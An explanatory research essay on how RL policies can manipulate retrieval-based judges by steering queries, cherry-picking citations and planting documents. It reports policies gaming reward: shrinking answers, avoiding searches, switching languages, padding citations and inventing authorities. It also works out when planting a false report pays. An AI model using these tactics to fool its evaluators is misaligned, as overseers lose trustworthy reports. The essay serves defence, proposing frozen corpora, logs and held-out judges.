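Suppose a policy takes an action $a$, such as writing an answer or managing the bridge repair, and a judge scores it after reading some documents. The reward is

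$$r(a) = J(a, D(a)).$$

The documents $D$ depend on the action, and they can do so in three ways:

$$D(a) = R\big(q(a),\,C(a)\big)\cup L(a).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the set of queries the judge writes after reading the policy's output, $C(a)$ is the corpus at the time of the search, $R$ picks the top few documents, and $L(a)$ is the set of pages the judge opens because the policy cited them.

On the *query route*, the policy's wording influences what the judge searches for. If its report on the bridge focuses on the engineers' inspection, the judge may look up the inspection and never search for lane closures. On the *citation route*, the policy chooses pages for the judge to open. It could cite the March story and the resident's blog post and leave out the council's notice. On the *planting route*, the policy creates or changes documents that the judge later finds.

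The effect of the documents can be separated from the rest of the score. If the policy switches from action $a$ to action $a'$, the reward changes by

$$\big[J(a',D(a))-J(a,D(a))\big]+\big[J(a',D(a'))-J(a',D(a))\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in score when the judge reads the same documents both times, and the second is the change that comes from different documents. The second bracket can be large even when the policy hasn't cheated. For example, if the policy gets the bridge finished on time, the council will report that, and an outcome judge should give a higher score because of the report.

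### Is it tampering?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to tell good influence from bad, using diagrams with arrows from each action to whatever it can affect. In the bridge case, the honest path runs from the action to the state of the bridge, then to the documents and the score. A planted report creates a path directly from the action to the documents.

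Their analysis distinguishes two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes whatever computes the reward, such as the judge's instructions or code. In the other kind, it leaves the judge alone and changes the judge's input. They write the input as

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world, $O_t$ is what the reward function observes, and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how one leads to the other. An agent tampers with the input if it pushes this relationship outside the range that the designer intended. An unfinished bridge normally produces reports of an unfinished bridge, and a planted completion report breaks that link.

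Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid world where an agent earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its view of a goal area. The agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Planting a document is much like taping up a picture, while steering retrieval through queries or citations is closer to turning the camera. Everitt and colleagues allow some variation of this kind, so whether steering counts as tampering depends on how much choice the designer meant to leave the policy. A designer who asks for citations wants the policy to choose pages, but not to hide the ones that count against it.

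The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. If no path runs from the policy's actions through the corpus to the score, the policy can't raise the score by changing the corpus. If there is such a path, planting documents still might not raise the score, and the policy might not be able to plant them.

An agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to decide what to do. That reason doesn't apply to observations that only the reward function uses. A policy and its judge usually run separate searches, so the policy could plant a false report for the judge to retrieve without misleading itself.

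### When would planting pay?

Suppose the judge's ruling of "finished" earns 1 and "not finished" earns 0. The crew has missed the deadline, and a planted report would have an exposure of 0.2 and a following rate of 0.8. Planting it raises the expected score by

$$0.2\times0.8\times1=0.16.$$

Planting therefore yields a net gain whenever the expected deductions for writing the report and getting caught total less than 0.16. If writing the report takes 0.01 off the gain and the penalty for getting caught is 1, the operator must catch more than 15 percent of planted reports to make planting a net loss. If the penalty is 5, catching more than 3 percent is enough. An exposure of 0.2 is near the low end of what Zhang and Stadie measured for single planted articles in their small archives.

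The gain of 0.16 applies only when the judge would otherwise have ruled against the policy. If the policy finishes three quarters of its jobs on time and plants a report about every job, the average gain falls to 0.04 per job. A policy that plants a report only after it has failed gets the full 0.16 each time and faces the drawbacks of planting less often.

A positive payoff doesn't mean that training will find it. Most of the experiments below score several attempts at the same task and compare them. If attempt $i$ earns $r_i$, its advantage is

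$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose eight attempts fail, but one of them plants a report and scores 1. Its advantage is about 2.6, and the others get about −0.4, so a single lucky success gives training a strong push. But if all eight attempts share one live corpus and the report misleads the judge about all of them, every attempt scores 1. The advantages are then all zero, and training reinforces nothing.

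The policy also has to try planting a document before training can reward it. A training run with 8,000 questions and 16 attempts at each has 128,000 attempts. If the policy plants a document in one attempt out of 100,000, a run has 1.3 plantings on average and only about 0.2 that pay off, so most runs would never reward planting. Rewards are much more likely for a policy that posts updates as part of its job. It could announce too early that the repair is finished, without planning to deceive anyone, and the judge could find that announcement. Training would then favour premature announcements.

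### Policies that changed what the judge could check

Two experiments are relevant to the query route. In one, Chen and colleagues used their contradiction-checking judge to train models to make fewer false statements. The judge searched only pages collected in advance, so the policy couldn't plant anything, and the judge didn't open citations. But the policy's answer was still used as the search query for those pages, so its wording affected which passages the judge read.

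A false statement goes unpenalized if the retrieved passages are about something else. Chen and colleagues found the pages by searching Google with a reference answer, so if a policy strays from the topics in that answer, there will be fewer passages that could contradict it.

The policies in the study learned some ways of avoiding contradiction. Chen and colleagues penalised each model for drifting from its original behaviour. When the penalty was weak, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty fixed this. When the reward was based instead on the share of an answer's claims that no passage contradicted, the policy filled its answers with true but less relevant statements. Everitt and colleagues would call these behaviours gaming instead of tampering, since the policy exploited the scoring rule without breaking the link between the facts and the documents.

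For one 8-billion-parameter model, the main version of the training cut the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A different model checked these claims against passages about each person, so the improvement in accuracy didn't come just from gaming the training judge.

The policy had more control over the evidence in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026). It answered medical questions by searching a fixed collection of research abstracts and textbooks. A checker then split the answer into claims and compared them with what the policy had found. So when the policy chose its searches, it was also choosing the evidence the checker would use to test its answer.

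With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters. Shorter answers contain fewer claims for the checker to contradict. The researchers added a penalty for very short answers, which raised the average to 216 characters, but then 98 percent of the samples contained no search at all. After they added a small bonus for searching, 96.6 percent of samples included a search, and the average length fell to 141 characters. Later the policy began answering in Chinese, which the English-language checker handled badly, and continued until the researchers told it to use English.

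The scoring rule suggests one reason for a policy to avoid evidence. The checker scores each claim 1 if it is supported, $-1.5$ if it is contradicted and 0 if the checker can't settle it, then averages these scores after adjusting for its confidence. If a search would lead the checker to support half the claims and contradict 40 percent, the average at full confidence would be $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, whereas finding nothing would score 0. The actual searches may not have been that unfavourable, so this may be only part of the explanation.

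Searching less doesn't always make answers worse. In a separate test, the researchers limited searches on easier questions. The average fell from about one search per question to 0.3, and the answers matched doctors' reference answers as closely as before. Searching less is riskier for an outcome judge, which can seldom decide from memory.

Ji and colleagues conclude that training a model with a checker that often labels claims as supported is dangerous. One model trained with a classifier that labeled only 54 percent of claims as supported didn't develop the same series of shortcuts. But when they used the same classifier to train another model, it labeled 85 percent of claims as supported, and that model didn't develop the shortcuts either. A high support rate therefore can't be the whole cause. Each result also comes from only one training run.

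### Choosing evidence that looks convincing

OpenAI's *WebGPT* paper (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) warned about gaming through citations. The researchers trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser and to quote passages from the pages it visited. People used these quotes to compare answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons to predict people's preferences. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest.

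References made the comparisons easier, because checking whether a passage supports a claim takes less work than researching the claim from scratch. But Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that judging answers this way rewarded the model for cherry-picking sources that people would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this problem in answers that accepted a question's hidden assumptions. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, the model answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

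In the bridge case, a judge that opens only the March story and the blog post sees two pages that suggest an on-time finish and none that suggest a delay. It could check both citations perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict. As one remedy, Nakano and colleagues suggest debate, in which models learn to find evidence for and against a claim. The judge could also run its own searches, though the policy's wording may influence those too.

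*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows how a policy can pad its explanations with irrelevant reasons when the judge doesn't penalise them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used small programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The policy had to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. The researchers could compute the real reasons exactly, so they knew each explanation's true quality as well as the score it earned in training.

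One training judge checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, so the policy cited more and more of them. In one late example, it cited eight when three would have been enough. The judge's score ended at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained with an exact judge instead reached 0.838 and 0.905.

The padding also appeared with a second software framework and another model. The flawed judge did worse than the exact one in all ten of those runs, but the loss in quality was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original setup. These results are good evidence that policies learn to pad, but a poor guide to how much harm padding would do elsewhere. The study involved no retrieval, so it applies to gaming through citations only by analogy. A judge that checks only whether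 the cited pages support an answer would have the same flaw, and the extra citations could crowd better evidence out of its context.

A trained policy can also invent an authority. Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) that one policy learned to justify its answers with a made-up rule. Judges gave it credit, including one that was not used in its training. The rule was in the answer itself, and the judges did no searching. The result shows that training can produce false authority, but not that it can lead a policy to publish false authority for a judge to retrieve.

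### A model that wrote its own search results

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to planting. Song and colleagues trained models to answer questions by searching a local copy of Wikipedia from 2019. During training, a model sometimes skipped the query and wrote its own text where the search results should have been. The researchers responded by tightening their format rules, and in the main stage of training an answer that broke the rules lost 2 points.

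This resembles the planting route only in form. The reward came from comparing the final answer word by word with a reference answer, and no judge retrieved the invented documents, so these documents could affect the score only by influencing what the model wrote next.

Nakano and colleagues had described real planting as a hypothetical. If WebGPT could fill in web forms, they wrote, "it could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference". They expected reinforcement learning to reinforce this behavior if the model ever discovered it, even if no human had demonstrated it. But they rated the risk as very low, because WebGPT could only send search queries and follow existing links.

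The sceptic's main argument is that a policy can't learn to plant documents if its training environment doesn't let it write publicly. Chen and colleagues' policy couldn't change the stored pages, Ji and colleagues used a fixed collection, and Song and colleagues used an old copy of Wikipedia. Developers have reason to train this way, because local searches are faster and cheaper than live ones. If most training environments allow no public writing, most policies will never get the chance to learn planting.

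Even with public access, a policy's posts would often come too late. Liu, Hong and colleagues' posts about an invented concept took at least a day to appear in AI search tools' answers, so a judge that scores an attempt within minutes would finish before a similar post could affect it.

The sceptic is probably right about systems trained to answer questions from a fixed collection. The argument is weaker for agents whose work involves writing. A policy that manages repairs may need to update a work log, send progress reports or edit the council's website, and an outcome judge will naturally look there. The policy doesn't need access to the public web if its own log is part of the judge's corpus. There may be no delay either, because a file or database record is available as soon as the policy saves it. If the judge rules weeks after an event, a search engine also has plenty of time to index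 a public page.

### Would freezing the corpus solve it?

The main remedy is to copy the corpus before the policy acts and let the judge search only the copy. In the formula for $D(a)$, this replaces $C(a)$ with a fixed $C_0$. The action then has no path to the corpus the judge searches, so by Everitt and colleagues' test, the policy has no incentive to plant documents during that attempt.

This works well for settled facts. If the question is when an old bridge opened, the judge doesn't need anything written after the policy answers. Chen and colleagues use stored pages in this way, though they concede that pages collected in advance may miss some relevant evidence.

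The copy has to be an actual saved copy rather than a live search engine with a date filter, because El Lahib and colleagues found that pages often contain text from after their stated dates. It also has to predate everything that the policy and its earlier versions wrote. Otherwise, a page planted in one training run could end up in the corpus for the next.

Freezing preserves existing errors, such as the false advance on the Myrnohrad map. Arunkumar and colleagues' results suggest that some outdated evidence is tolerable in training. One of their judges used an old set of rules with one rule missing. The policies trained on it ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as those trained on the exact judge. The outdated judge often gave the wrong score but still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and training depends mainly on the ranking.

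An outcome judge can't rank attempts this way if its evidence predates the outcome. Suppose the operator freezes the corpus on 1 June, so that it contains the March story about an expected early finish but not the council's notice of 2 July. The judge would have the same documents whether or not the crew finished on time. It might give every attempt the same score, and the policy would then learn nothing from training. Or it might rely on the policy's own account, and training would reward whichever account sounded best.

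Arunkumar and colleagues saw another form of the first problem. One of their judges checked only whether the policy had named the right decision and ignored its reasons. The policy almost always named the right one, so the scores were identical and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

A frozen corpus also doesn't block the other two routes. The policy's wording can still steer searches within the copy, and its citations can still draw attention to the most favourable pages. The operator can reduce the steering by writing the queries from the question alone, as Kota's fixed template does, but the judge might then miss evidence about an unexpected claim in the answer.

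### Letting in new evidence safely

An outcome judge needs documents from after the action, so the operator has to control where they come from. The most direct option is to use sources that the policy can't write to. For the bridge, these might include a traffic sensor or the council's records, provided the policy has no login for either. What happens to the bridge can then still affect the score through these documents, but the policy can't alter them directly.

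Denying the policy a login may not be enough. If it emails the council to say that the work is complete, a clerk might copy the statement into an official notice without visiting the bridge. The judge would then find the policy's claim under the council's name. For small jobs, the policy's own records may be the only ones, so a judge that ignores them may have to rule "not enough information".

The operator can instead log everything the policy writes and check retrieved documents against the log. Everitt and colleagues analyse a general version, in which the reward depends on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. They show that such a reward can avoid input tampering if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. But their proof uses a reward for following that one way of acting, and they point out that anyone who could write it down could usually program the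 behaviour directly.

If a log catches 90 percent of planted reports before the judge reads them, the gain from planting falls from 0.16 to 0.016. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each report caught would make planting a clear loss, since the expected penalty of 0.09 would exceed the remaining gain. The policy might still learn to plant in ways that the log misses, such as by asking someone else to post the report. Ji and colleagues found that fixing one shortcut repeatedly exposed another.

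The judge shouldn't automatically discard everything in the log. If the task was to repair a website, the policy wrote the repaired page, but that page is also the best evidence of success. The judge should inspect it but shouldn't treat a progress report by the same policy as independent confirmation. Labelling each document with its author would help, although in earlier experiments models often used such labels poorly.

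Everitt and colleagues also discuss basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. A policy that had planted a completion report would presumably still believe the bridge was unfinished. Applying this to a language model would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, and the model would also need enough honest evidence to form accurate ones.

### A second judge that training never uses

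The remaining option is to compare the training judge with a held-out judge, whose scores never enter the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison, without retrieval, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using another model, the verifier, to check each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). A panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same rubric but did not influence training.

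Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had just started crediting. The table shows the share of that credit, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

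With the weak verifier, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, so the training score alone gave no reason to stop. These results concern errors in the judging itself, $J$, not changes in $D$. They aren't direct evidence about any of the three routes, but they support using a held-out judge.

A strong verifier seems to help in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, whereas Ji and colleagues had trouble with their strong checker. However, the two studies define "strong" differently, and GPT-4o-mini is the strong checker in Ji and colleagues' study but the weak verifier in Mahmoud and colleagues'. Ji and colleagues call a checker strong if it labels many claims as supported, while Mahmoud and colleagues call a verifier strong if it agrees with the panel. A judge that gives credit too easily can be strong by the first definition and weak by the second.

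When the panel of three models judged by the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong verifier on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate, and the rubric gave little weight to length or inaccuracy.

A held-out judge that searches the same corpus as the training judge could be fooled by the same planted documents. Suppose a planted report has fooled the training judge, and the held-out judge retrieves that report 90 percent of the time and follows it in 80 percent of those cases. The held-out judge would then be fooled too in 72 percent of cases, and only the remaining 28 percent would show up as disagreements. A held-out judge with a separate corpus that the policy can't reach would disagree nearly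 every time it had good evidence of its own.

The two judges also disagree because of ordinary errors. If they normally disagree on 10 percent of verdicts, a policy that succeeds at planting documents in 1 percent of its attempts would hardly change the total. Mahmoud and colleagues' focus on newly credited criteria helps because it separates what the policy has just learned in training from errors that were there at the start. An operator could similarly look at the kinds of task on which the policy has recently begun to win and send a sample of those verdicts to people who can check what happened.

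The operator can also test the judge before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each of their judges preferred the worse of two explanations. A judge that ignored the reasons chose the worse one about half the time, no better than chance, and the one that rewarded padding chose it 21 percent of the time. Together with whether a judge tended to score too high or too low, this error rate helped predict what would go wrong in training, but not how much quality the policy would lose.

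For a retrieval-based judge, each pair could contain a job done properly and a failed job with a planted report of success. Counting how often the judge prefers the failed job would show whether planting could earn a policy more reward, but not whether a policy would discover planting. Testing that would require a training run in a closed copy of the web where the policy can publish pages and the judge can find them.
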